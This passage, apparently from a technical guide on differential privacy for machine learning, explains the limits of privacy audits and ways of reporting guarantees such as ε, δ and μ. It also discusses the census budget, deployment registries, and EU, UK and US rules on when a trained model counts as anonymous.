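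The row of zeros is less conclusive than it looks because only 80 of the secrets occurred 50 times. If an attack fails on all 80, the real success rate for similar secrets could still be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence), and a company with 100,000 such secrets might then expose thousands of them. The models were also small, and larger ones tend to memorise more.

Noor and colleagues found that membership scores didn't reliably identify which secrets the attacker could extract, so a low score for one record isn't enough to show that its content is safe. A developer should run both membership and extraction tests on a model trained on private messages.

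### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows that one method, with certain information, did not work on the records tested. It cannot lower the proven ε or rule out a better attack later. Desfontaines describes the real risk as lying somewhere between the differential privacy guarantee and the attack result, because the guarantee is an upper bound on what a model could leak and the attack gives a lower bound.

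A tester can learn little from a failed attack unless the same attack succeeds on an ordinary model trained without privacy noise, so the tester should always run it on such a model first. When Jayaraman and Evans attacked their simple classifier of photographs at ε = 1,000, only 55% of the records that the attack flagged were members of the training set, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 56% for the same classifier without privacy noise, so the attack was too weak against this kind of model to test the noise.

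An audit that finds little leakage is stronger evidence of privacy if the tester adapted the attack to the defence, used canaries at least as exposed as the most exposed real person, and ran enough trials to detect a small risk. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attacker the tester imitated. For example, an audit through a chatbot's public interface doesn't show what someone could do with the model's weights, which matters if the company later publishes them.

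### When to go back a step

Some test results are reasons to change more than the noise:

| Result | What to revisit |
|---|---|
| The audit's lower limit is above the reported ε | The code and the accounting, for example shuffled batches reported as random sampling |
| The attack also fails on a model trained without noise | The attack and the canaries |
| The attacker recovers repeated canaries but not single ones | The privacy unit |
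| Attackers without the model guess the secret more often than the team assumed | The baseline, and then ε |
| Reconstructions are too inaccurate to count as harm but still reveal a trait that patients want hidden | The definition of harm |
| Accuracy falls too far for a small group | The noise, the task or the amount of data from that group |

An audit result above the reported ε should stop the release, because the model probably doesn't have the guarantee the developer is claiming. At 95% confidence, a correct system can still produce such a result by chance in up to one audit in 20, so the team should repeat the audit before looking for a bug.

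Adding noise to a trained model's answers doesn't help if people already have its weights. The team has to train again, and if outsiders have seen the first model, its ε still counts towards the total for the same records.

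## Reporting the guarantee so that others can judge it

Once a model has passed its tests, the developer has to tell other people how well it protects the training data. Most developers report a single pair of numbers, such as ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Even when both numbers are correct, a reader who has only those numbers can rank two systems in the wrong order or mistake a useful guarantee for an empty one.

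### Two ways to misread a pair

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems that add Gaussian noise, one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and the other with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Comparing only the values of ε ranks them in the wrong order, because the system with ε = 8 is slightly more private, whatever false-alarm rate the attacker accepts. Its μ, which summarizes the trade-off curve in one number, is 1.26, compared with 1.31 for the other system.

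This happens because the same noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and ε rises as δ falls. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the more private system would have an ε of about 5.7 instead of 8. Developers usually set δ based on dataset size, so ε values for models trained on different datasets are often not comparable. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, add that there is no agreed rule for how small δ must be, so a developer can choose a larger δ to report a smaller ε.

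An (ε, δ) pair can also make a guarantee look much weaker than it is. In 2022, De and colleagues trained a classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, the pair alone guarantees only that the attacker will detect at most 99.95% of the training photographs. Gomez and colleagues calculated the full trade-off curve from the training settings and found a limit of 61%.

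The pair gives such a loose bound because it supplies only two constraints. The first caps the detection rate at roughly e^ε times the false-alarm rate. That cap is far above 100% here, so it rules nothing out. The second sets a minimum miss rate, which at this ε is only about one photograph in 2,000.

The (ε, δ) pair also overstates the risk at smaller budgets. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych gives the example of Gaussian noise with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Going by the pair alone, an attacker with a 12% false-alarm rate could detect up to 88% of members, but the full curve shows that the attacker could detect at most about 25%.

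### The census figure of 19.61

After the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau added noise to the population counts that states use to draw electoral districts, and announced a total ε of 19.61. At that value, the factor e^ε is about 330 million, so the guarantee seems to provide almost no protection. In a report for the Bureau, the scientific advisory group JASON calculated that this ε would allow an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate to have a detection rate of 99.9999997%.

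Terada and colleagues used the Bureau's documents and public code to work out where 19.61 came from:

1. The Bureau kept its accounts in zCDP, where budgets (written ρ) simply add up. It spent a ρ of about 2.56 on the data about people and 0.07 on the data about housing units.
2. It converted each budget to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which gave 17.14 and 2.47.
3. The press release added these two values of ε to get 19.61.

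Adding the two values of ρ first and converting the total gives 17.44, the figure in the Bureau's budget document. Wrongly converting each ρ before adding therefore accounts for more than two units of the announced ε. The last digit of the announced figure also reflects rounding, since the unrounded ε values add up to 19.62.

Announcing 17.44 would hardly have helped, because that pair also allows a detection rate of nearly 100%. The Bureau loses most of the information when it converts ρ to a single pair. Terada and colleagues therefore returned to ρ and calculated the highest detection rate it allows at three false-alarm rates. For each false-alarm rate, they found the ε that would give the same limit under pure differential privacy.

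| False-alarm rate | Proven limit on detection | Equivalent ε | Estimated limit on detection | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

In the first row, pure differential privacy caps the detection rate at e^ε times 1%. A cap of 69.8% requires e^ε to be 69.8, so ε is 4.25. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the constraint on misses is stricter, so the equivalent ε rises again to 3.18.

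The estimates in the last two columns approximate the Bureau's noise, which takes only whole-number values, with ordinary Gaussian noise. They agree to two decimal places with simulations in which Kifer and colleagues drew a million samples for each of the two possibilities the attacker has to tell apart, but they aren't proven limits.

These results are a good reason to stop citing 19.61 as evidence that the Bureau's noise was useless. But with an ε of 2.94 at a 5% false-alarm rate, an attacker could still detect almost 95% of targets. The lowest false-alarm rate in the table is also high for a national census. Among 330 million people, an attacker with a 1% rate would wrongly flag over three million, so someone searching for a rare trait would need a much lower rate. At one false alarm in a million, the Gaussian estimate corresponds to an ε of about 8.8.

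The guarantee also has a condition that none of these numbers includes. The Bureau published some figures exactly, such as each state's population and the number of housing units in each block. The limits apply only when both possibilities the attacker is comparing would produce those same figures.

### Reporting μ instead

Gomez and colleagues want a reported privacy measure to have one or two parameters, one of which works as a budget. A smaller budget should always mean stronger privacy, and the measure should accurately describe the privacy of common methods such as DP-SGD. They conclude that μ meets all three requirements.

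Regret measures how accurately a guarantee is reported. It is how far the true trade-off curve would have to shift before the reported guarantee was at least as private at every point. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, reporting μ = 1.57 has a regret of 0.1%, compared with more than 20% for the (ε, δ) pair. If the regret is below 1%, the report overstates the attacker's greatest advantage by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, DP-SGD meets this standard when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps.

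Readers who can estimate an attacker's baseline success can also use μ to account for some of the context. At μ = 1.57, a baseline of 0.01% can rise to at most 1.6%, and a baseline of 1% can rise to at most 22%.

μ doesn't suit every method. For randomised response the regret is 5.8%, and the fit is worst at low false-alarm rates. If a developer knows only a single (ε, δ) pair with a nonzero δ, there may be no finite μ. In such cases Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the trade-off curve, along with ε. Tables are harder to compare than single numbers. Terada and colleagues find the same drawback in the US standards agency's guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

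Terada and colleagues show how μ can be misleading when the noise isn't Gaussian. They compare Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. They add each, with a variance of 2, to a statistic that one person can change by at most 1.

| | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 (δ = 0) | 4.49 (δ = 10⁻¹⁰) |
| μ | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | 2.7% | 5.3% |
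| Highest detection rate at 50% false alarms | 81.6% | 76.0% |

Laplace noise protects better than Gaussian noise against an attacker who avoids false alarms, but worse against one who tolerates many. It looks much safer when the two are compared by ε, and less safe when they are compared by μ.

### Converting between μ and ε

An organisation that wants to switch to μ has to decide which values are acceptable, and existing recommendations are in terms of ε. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, therefore looked for the μ that carries the same risk as a given ε under pure differential privacy. They matched the two in three ways:

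- by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, at a fixed false-alarm rate
- by the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct, at a fixed detection rate
- by the usual conversion to ε at a fixed δ.

For ε = 1, the matching μ ranges from about 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the method and the fixed rate. Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ ≈ ε/5 for general use, and ε/3 where low-probability events can be ignored.

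The two rules differ at low false-alarm rates. Under pure differential privacy with ε = 1, the detection rate is at most 2.7 times the false-alarm rate. With μ = 0.2, the ratio is still 2.4 at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. With μ = 1/3, the ratio is 2.3 at a false-alarm rate of 1% but 4.2 at one in 100,000.

An agency that now requires ε ≤ 1 could use the divide-by-five rule to require μ ≤ 0.2. Converting a poorly justified threshold doesn't justify it, and the case for accepting the customary limit of ε = 10 is no stronger when the limit is written as μ = 2. The rule is meant for setting budgets, so a developer who has already trained a model should calculate μ from the training settings instead of dividing the reported ε by five.

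Terada and colleagues would still report ε, but with a false-alarm rate or as a range over several rates. For the census, they report an ε of about 2.93 to 4.25 for false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. This preserves the ranking of any two methods at a given rate. It also makes the developer state how many wrong accusations the attacker would tolerate, which the false-alarm rate describes. δ has no such practical meaning.

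A developer could still choose a flattering range of false-alarm rates, as the census example shows. Also, when an organisation publishes several results from the same data, nobody can add these equivalent values of ε together. Terada and colleagues therefore want reports to include the original guarantee as well, so that others can continue the accounting.

### The case for keeping ε

Cyffers does not object to more precise accounting, but would convert the final result back into ε and δ so that everyone reports in the same format. No single number can rank every method correctly, and many kinds of guarantee can be converted to this pair. Cyffers thinks only the order of magnitude of ε matters, so a slightly loose conversion does little harm.

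That is a reasonable answer to the confusion between 6 and 8, but it is less convincing for the census, where conversion raised the upper limit on the detection rate, at a 1% false alarm rate, from about 70% to nearly 100%.

Cyffers's practical argument is stronger. If organisations keep hearing that nobody knows how to set ε, they may choose methods that seem easier to explain but guarantee nothing. Some of these methods measure how similar the released data are to the originals, which doesn't protect the data and can even leak more. Cyffers also cites InstaHide, which disguises training images. Its supporters kept promoting it after researchers had shown how to reconstruct the data. Cyffers thinks anyone who claims to protect privacy without differential privacy should have to justify the claim, rather than leave researchers to break each new method.

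Cyffers warns that doubts about ε may lead organisations to reject differential privacy, but doesn't measure how many do. The warning is still a good reason to present μ as a better description of the same guarantee, not as evidence that the guarantee has failed. A developer can easily publish both ε and μ.

All these proposals mainly help people compare methods. Both μ and the version of ε from Terada and colleagues also describe some attacks more accurately. But readers can't tell from any of these numbers what the privacy unit is or how harmful a leak would be, so a useful report has to include more than a number.

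### What experts would put on a label

For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts on differential privacy from ten organisations and asked what should appear on a privacy label, similar to the nutrition label on food. The answers fell into nine categories. The last column shows how many experts thought an item mattered to the general public, out of those who gave an opinion.

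| Category | What it includes | Matters to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | ε, δ and alternatives such as ρ | ε: 8 of 10; δ: 1 of 3 |
| Privacy unit | A record, a device, a person | 6 of 8 |
| Usefulness | Accuracy or error after adding noise | 2 of 5 |
| Mechanism | The kind of noise or algorithm | 0 of 4 |
| Algorithm settings | Clipping threshold, noise multiplier, batch size | 0 of 4 |
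| Deployment model | Who handles the data before the noise | 3 of 3 |
| Empirical measurements | Results of attacks and audits | 2 of 2 |
| Interpretation | False-alarm and detection rates | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | Purpose of the release, software, public data used | No count |

Seven experts said that people often overlook the privacy unit. Dibia and colleagues describe an urban mobility study that did not state its unit clearly, which led other researchers to think its guarantee was weaker than claimed. The original team had to publish a clarification.

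The experts agreed much more about what to disclose than about good values. They mentioned values of ε from 0.001 to 20, and five experts regarded 4 or less as common or ideal. Their advice on δ varied even more. One suggested 1/√n, where n is the number of records. For a million records, that is 0.001, and the worst computation the definition allows would expose 1,000 people on average. Another suggested a formula that gives a δ about 14,000 times smaller.

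Dibia and colleagues also report a benchmark for detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%. A detection rate of 10% to 30% counts as strong protection, and 40% to 70% counts as meaningful protection. By this standard, the CIFAR-10 classifier has meaningful protection, with a detection rate of 61% at a 10% false-alarm rate. The census's proven limit of almost 95% at a 5% false-alarm rate is above both ranges.

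Some items on the label could backfire. One expert feared that organisations would use accuracy figures to persuade people to accept weaker privacy. Another worried that reports of failed attacks could become "privacy theater" if they described only the average case.

Ten experts liked a proposed label with two layers, a short summary for everyone and technical details for specialists. The researchers had suggested this design, so the experts didn't arrive at it independently. The study also didn't test whether the public understands such a label, so it is better evidence about what specialists need to check than about how to explain a guarantee to patients.

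### From a list of epsilons to a public registry

Dwork and colleagues proposed their Epsilon Registry in 2019 to help engineers learn from one another and to encourage companies to offer better privacy. If companies had to publish their choices, customers and regulators could compare them.

For several years the closest thing to a registry was a blog post, Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Its main section includes only projects that have published their parameters and privacy unit. Harvard researchers later pointed out in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) that the list left out much of what a reader needs to understand a deployment, and that it depended on one person to maintain it.

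In 2024 Oblivious, a privacy company, began a more systematic version with OpenDP, an open-source software project based at Harvard. The Harvard researchers designed a form for describing each deployment and tested a prototype with practitioners. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced the public version, which had more than 30 entries by early 2026. According to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, contributors include Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's national statistics office.

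The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, may take over the registry. Howarth, Altman and colleagues proposed that NIST host it in a draft NIST report, *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), and the agency collected public comments until December 2025. In February 2026, Gary Howarth of NIST gave an approximate launch date of August 2026 in his slides, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*. The group was still revising its proposal in March, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*, and NIST does not appear to have announced a launch since.

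The registry makes choices easier to find, but a listing is not an endorsement. Organisations report their own deployments, and under the NIST plan an editorial board would check whether entries are complete without judging their quality. OpenDP hopes that best practices will emerge from the baseline set by existing deployments. But newcomers may copy a common ε without checking that the circumstances that justified it apply to them, which is how ε = 10 became customary in machine learning. Listing the privacy unit and the deployment model beside each ε should make that mistake less likely.

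### A report that a reviewer could check

The CIFAR-10 classifier makes a good example because Gomez and colleagues give all the settings needed to recalculate its guarantee. A report on it could look like this:

| Item | Entry | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | A 40-layer image classifier trained on 50,000 photographs, with no pretraining | Whether any other data went into the model |
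| Privacy unit | One photograph, added or removed | Whether the data contain duplicates or several photographs of one person |
| Who is kept out | Anyone who sees the noisy updates or the finished model, but not the developer, who holds the photographs | Who could see the data before the developer added noise |
| Training | DP-SGD with noise multiplier σ = 9.4, sampling probability q = 16,384/50,000 and T = 2,000 steps | Whether the code samples each photograph independently, as the accounting assumes, or shuffles them |
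| Guarantee | μ = 1.57, with a regret of 0.1%; originally reported as ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Whether accounting software gives the same μ |
| Limits on membership attacks | Detection of 6%, 22% and 61% at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% | Whether the figures follow from μ |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | Accuracy for each kind of image |
| Possible harm | None, because the photographs are already public | For private data, the written definition of harm and the attacker's baseline |

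A reviewer can roughly check the guarantee by hand. With this much noise, μ is close to q√T/σ, which is 0.328 × 44.7 / 9.4, or 1.56. The published figure should come from accounting software because this estimate can be slightly too low, but the estimate is good enough to catch a large mistake. For example, a summary table in Gomez and colleagues' paper lists μ = 1.3 for this classifier, which doesn't fit the settings.

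A clinic that used the same settings on 50,000 private skin photographs would have the same guarantee for each photograph. It would also need to report its privacy audit, including the number of trials, the kind of canaries and how well the same attack worked on a model trained without noise.

The reviewer should then ask how many photographs each patient supplied. For a patient with three, group privacy multiplies μ by three, to 4.71, so an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate could detect up to 99% of such patients instead of 22%. The clinic should therefore state the largest number of photographs from any one patient beside the privacy unit, and give the guarantee for that patient too.

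## What laws and standards ask for

The clinic in the last example would also have to comply with the law, but none of the main authorities in the EU, the UK or the US requires a particular ε for machine learning. Their tests assess how likely it is that someone could identify a person.

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identifying data as legal rather than technical, since the law regulates data that identify a person. The law therefore either applies to a model or doesn't, but ε can take any value, so somebody has to decide at which value the law stops applying.

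### NIST's guidelines on differential privacy

The closest thing to a standard for differential privacy is Special Publication 800-226, a set of voluntary guidelines by Near and colleagues. NIST published it in March 2025 to help organisations judge claims made by sellers of privacy software, such as the claim that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

The guidelines arrange the things to check as a pyramid. In the version NIST released with the 2023 draft, ε is the smallest block, at the top, and data exposure during collection is the largest, at the bottom. The blocks between them include the privacy unit, the algorithm, the people who have to be trusted, and security. The upper blocks depend on the lower ones, so a small ε doesn't help patients if a thief can copy their records from the hospital's server.

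NIST's slides on the draft list four hazards:

- **Setting and interpreting ε.** People may choose a value without knowing what it means for the data in question.
- **Faulty algorithms.** A mistake in the code can break the guarantee, as when developers shuffle the data but report the ε for random sampling.
- **Systemic bias.** Noise can distort results for some groups more than others.
- **Security.** Attackers may reach the data without going through the private computation at all.

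According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the privacy compliance company Captain Compliance, the final guidelines contain a warning about high values of ε but no limit. Near and colleagues reportedly doubt that values above 10 protect people well, especially outliers, and treat the choice of ε as an open question. The threshold of 10 is close to the upper boundary in Google's three tiers and has the same weakness.

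Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the NIST guidelines, said at their release, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Organisations have to choose that balance each time they use differential privacy. Howarth added that small groups tend to stand out, so protecting them may take more noise. This is a problem for medical models, where noise already tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups.

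### When an AI model counts as anonymous in the EU

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data but not anonymous information, so the owner of an anonymous model may have no duties under the GDPR when sharing it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities work together, considers that the GDPR would not apply to running an anonymous model even if its developer had broken the law during training. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

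In 2024 the Irish authority asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects that idea, because a model's parameters can retain information about people in a form that someone could later extract. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For other models, two things must both be very unlikely:

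1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The likelihood of each has to be "insignificant", but not necessarily zero, for every person in the training data. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on the data, the training method, how the developer releases the model, what other information an attacker could get, how much time and money the attacker would need, and how technology is developing.

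This test has much in common with the earlier steps of specifying an attacker and a baseline. It also rules out relying on averages.

The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that can make people harder to identify, but does not give a value for ε. Authorities should also look at how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether anyone reviewed the code, and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. They may expect more testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

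By this test, a hospital could hardly rely on the medical imaging result at ε = 10⁹ alone, because it would also have to consider better attacks it could reasonably foresee.

The developer has to document all this, including the threat model, the test results, and who ran the tests and when. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the protection was effective, it can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data. So a developer who reports only ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ takes a legal risk and leaves readers poorly informed.

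### The 2026 draft guidelines

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted broader draft guidance on when data are anonymous. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow recent court rulings in treating anonymity as relative, so the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The hospital can identify the patients, but whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them.

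The EDPB's draft guidelines have three technical criteria. Roughly, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific about them. Data that pass all three are anonymous. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) and other legal summaries explain that if the data fail one, the organisation has to analyse the risk further before it can decide whether they are anonymous.

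The criterion on inference matters most for trained models, which usually contain no separate records to isolate or link. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the draft warns of attacks that can extract data from "supposedly-anonymous AI models". According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026), membership inference alone can violate this criterion, while inferences about a whole population do not. Differential privacy makes nearly the same distinction between inferences about individuals and inferences about a population.

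The EDPB takes a broad view of who might attack. Depending on the case, an organisation may have to consider rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. It also has to consider people who could get help from others, such as a business partner who lacks the skill to re-identify anyone but could easily hire someone who has it.

Two parts of the draft weaken common arguments for a large budget:

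- **Motivation.** The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would bother to attack, because motives are hard to prove and can change. What an attacker stands to gain still matters when weighed against the cost of an attack.
- **Promises.** A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition. It can only supplement technical protection. Even a real legal ban may not be enough if there is evidence that people ignore it.

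A developer can still argue that an attack is too expensive or requires information that nobody could get. A tester can check these claims more easily than claims about an attacker's motives.

The EDPB's draft guidance on anonymisation leaves the choice of technique to the organisation. According to digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB*, it gives no rule for when to use differential privacy or k-anonymity. The EDPB was still collecting comments in September 2026, and the final version is meant to replace guidance from 2014.

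### A change to the definition that the Council rejected

The legal definition of personal data nearly changed as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission wanted to reflect *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling on data in which codes replace names. The EU's top court had found that such data can be personal in some circumstances, so they may be anonymous in others.

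The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed unease about the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026. Later that month, a leaked draft showed that the member states had removed it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for replacing names with codes. The proposal then went into negotiations with the European Parliament, so the existing definition still applied.

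Developers lose little by this because the court's ruling already supports a relative test, and the EDPB has based its draft guidelines on it. But anyone planning a release for 2027 should check the final guidelines and the outcome of the negotiations.

### The UK, the US and ISO

In its March 2025 guidance on anonymisation, the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks whether the risk of identifying someone is sufficiently remote. It suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts without inside knowledge, wants to identify someone, and will search the internet, consult public records and ask questions. The intruder normally has no hacking skills and doesn't break the law.

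This intruder is much weaker than the attacker differential privacy assumes, and weaker than some on the EDPB's list. It is better suited to testing published tables than neural networks. An intruder who only searches public records would never try a membership attack, but someone with modest programming skills could run one from published code. Developers testing a model should therefore assume an attacker more skilled than the basic version of this intruder.

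US law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the privacy rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers most hospitals and health insurers. The rule gives two ways for health information to count as de-identified. One, called Safe Harbor, requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and full-face photographs, and to know of no way to identify people from what remains.

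The other method is expert determination. A qualified statistician must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone, using the information alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. According to the US health department's guidance, no single number counts as very small in every case.

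Safe Harbor was written for records and suits models poorly. A hospital can delete every name from its training data and still produce a model that has memorised a patient's rare combination of symptoms. Expert determination suits models better because the expert can examine what the model reveals.

ISO/IEC 27559, an international standard from 2022, describes a process for organisations that share data. They assess the setting in which they will share the data, then the data themselves, then the risk of identification, and they keep managing that risk after the release. The process is useful for organising the work, but the standard doesn't set a value for ε either.

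### What a fixed limit would gain and lose

The European Medicines Agency does recommend a numerical limit on privacy risk, though for documents rather than models. It publishes clinical reports that drug companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine, and the companies must anonymise the patients first. They can either show that the reports meet criteria like the EDPB's or estimate the risk of re-identification, for which the recommended limit is 0.09, or about one chance in 11. That is roughly the risk when every patient looks the same as ten others.

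| Rule or guidance | What it requires or recommends | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-226 | Checking every part of a differential privacy guarantee | None |
| GDPR, as the EDPB interprets it | An insignificant likelihood of identification | None |
| UK guidance | A sufficiently remote risk | None |
| HIPAA expert determination | A very small risk | None |
| ISO/IEC 27559 | A process for assessing and managing risk | None for ε |
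| European Medicines Agency | A low risk of re-identification in clinical reports | 0.09 |

A fixed limit has advantages. A company knows in advance what it has to achieve, and an inspector can check the result without repeating the whole analysis. A fixed limit also leaves less room for self-serving assumptions. Under a case-by-case test, a developer who wants to release a model can assume a weak attacker and an optimistic baseline, and a small authority may not have the staff to challenge those assumptions.

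Vague standards can still lead to fines. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data that were supposedly anonymous but were not. But a fine comes after the data are released, when it may be too late to recall them.

The trouble with the agency's approach is that 0.09 isn't a budget. Someone still has to estimate the risk, and the estimate depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a regulator borrowed the number and required that nobody could guess a patient's secret from a model with more than a 9% chance of being right. The odds rule gives the largest ε that guarantees this under pure differential privacy, where ε covers replacing one patient's data:

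| Attacker's chance without the model | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Impossible |
| 1 in 20 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 11.5 |

So even a fixed limit on harm doesn't correspond to a single ε. If the regulator instead fixed ε at, say, 4.6, that limit would be too strict for the secret in the last row and far too lax for the one in the second row. Developers could also meet it by choosing a smaller privacy unit.

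The European Commission planned to specify how Google must anonymise the search data it shares with competitors. In a letter to the Commission, EDPB chair Talus (2026) similarly cautioned that the same measures might not be sufficient where the legal or practical circumstances differ.

A regulator could combine the two approaches. It could accept that a model leaks little about anyone's own data if the developer guarantees, say, ε ≤ 1 with a very small δ for all of each person's data. Developers with a larger ε would have to provide evidence about attackers and harms. HIPAA already offers a choice between a simple list and an expert's judgement. The EDPB's draft likewise includes a "simplified approach" that ignores differences between attackers, which is easier to apply but can class data as personal when the law would not.

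With an ε that small, the regulator wouldn't need to know who the attacker is. But few medical developers could use the easy route today, given how much accuracy the skin lesion model lost at ε = 1, so most would still need the case-by-case assessment.

### The US order against added noise

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" in statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, DAO 216-26, does not apply to machine learning.

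The bureaus must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping places together. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. The department says it aims to give the public accurate and objective information, and it considers noise inconsistent with its policies. The complaint about accuracy has some basis. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines acknowledges that the 2020 census figures were less accurate than those from 2010, and that the errors were much easier to see.

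But coarsening also removes information, and it can fail to protect people. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers, gives the example of a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistics cover only groups of businesses, so no figure describes a single one. Suppose the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned, and the totals include these:

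- 50 people work in North Bend's two businesses.
- 30 people work in bottling across the county.
- 60 people work in the two publicly owned businesses.

Adding the first and third totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the 30 bottling workers leaves 80, so the brewery has 40 employees. Its competitors now know its exact size, even though only totals were published.

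Dwork also argues that the order skipped required administrative procedures and serves political interests, since noise would prevent anyone from working out individuals' citizenship from census data. Publishing identifiable census answers is still a crime, and the order states that it doesn't override other laws. The bureaus therefore have the same duty to protect confidentiality but fewer ways to do it. Desfontaines expects their statistics to become either much less useful or unsafe.

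The dispute was still going on in October 2026. In *Counted*, Hardy (2026) introduced a panel at Harvard that included Dwork. Hardy said the proposals for the 2030 census included changes to privacy protection that would greatly affect how much data the Bureau could share.

### A hospital that wants to publish a diagnostic model

Suppose the clinic with 50,000 private skin photographs is a hospital that wants to let anyone download its model. It trained the model with μ = 1.57 per photograph, and some patients supplied three photographs. An insurer has obtained a person's photographs through a data breach and thinks there is a 1% chance that the hospital treated that person. The table shows how much a positive result from a membership attack could raise that probability if the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-patients.

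| Guarantee | Highest detection rate | Highest suspicion after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1.57, patient with one photograph | 22% | 18% |
| μ = 4.71, the same model and a patient with three | 99% | 50% |
| μ = 0.2 for everything from one patient | 1.7% | 1.7% |

These are upper bounds, and an insurer that only downloads the model would probably fall well short of them. But for the first model, the guarantee alone can't show that the risk is insignificant for every patient, because it allows suspicion of some patients to rise from 1% to 50%. The hospital would need strong evidence from attacks, or it could retrain the model with more noise and the patient as the privacy unit.

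Its evidence would differ somewhat between the EU and the US:

| | EU | US, by expert determination |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Anyone who might get the model, including criminals and people who know a patient | Anticipated recipients, which for a public download means almost anyone |
| What to show | An insignificant chance of obtaining any patient's data from the weights or from queries | A very small risk that a recipient could identify a patient |
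| Use of the privacy guarantee | A limit on leakage per patient, with the unit, δ and accounting | The same limit, as one part of the expert's analysis |
| Tests | Membership, extraction and reconstruction attacks, with results for the most exposed patients | Whatever attacks the expert considers relevant to identification |
| Who judges | The hospital first, then the data protection authority if it investigates | A qualified expert, whose documented analysis the health department can review |
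| After the release | Regular checks as attacks improve | A new determination if circumstances change |

The hospital could prepare one file for both, containing the written definition of harm, the audit and the full privacy guarantee. The file should use the stricter EU requirement to protect every patient, because an expert who looked only at the average risk could miss the risk to the patients with three photographs.

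Keeping the model on the hospital's own servers would reduce the number of possible attackers, and EU authorities might then accept less testing, but the servers must be secure. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company can't treat shared data as anonymous because criminals could break into its outdated systems and steal the information needed to identify people. The company decides to upgrade its security and test the data again.

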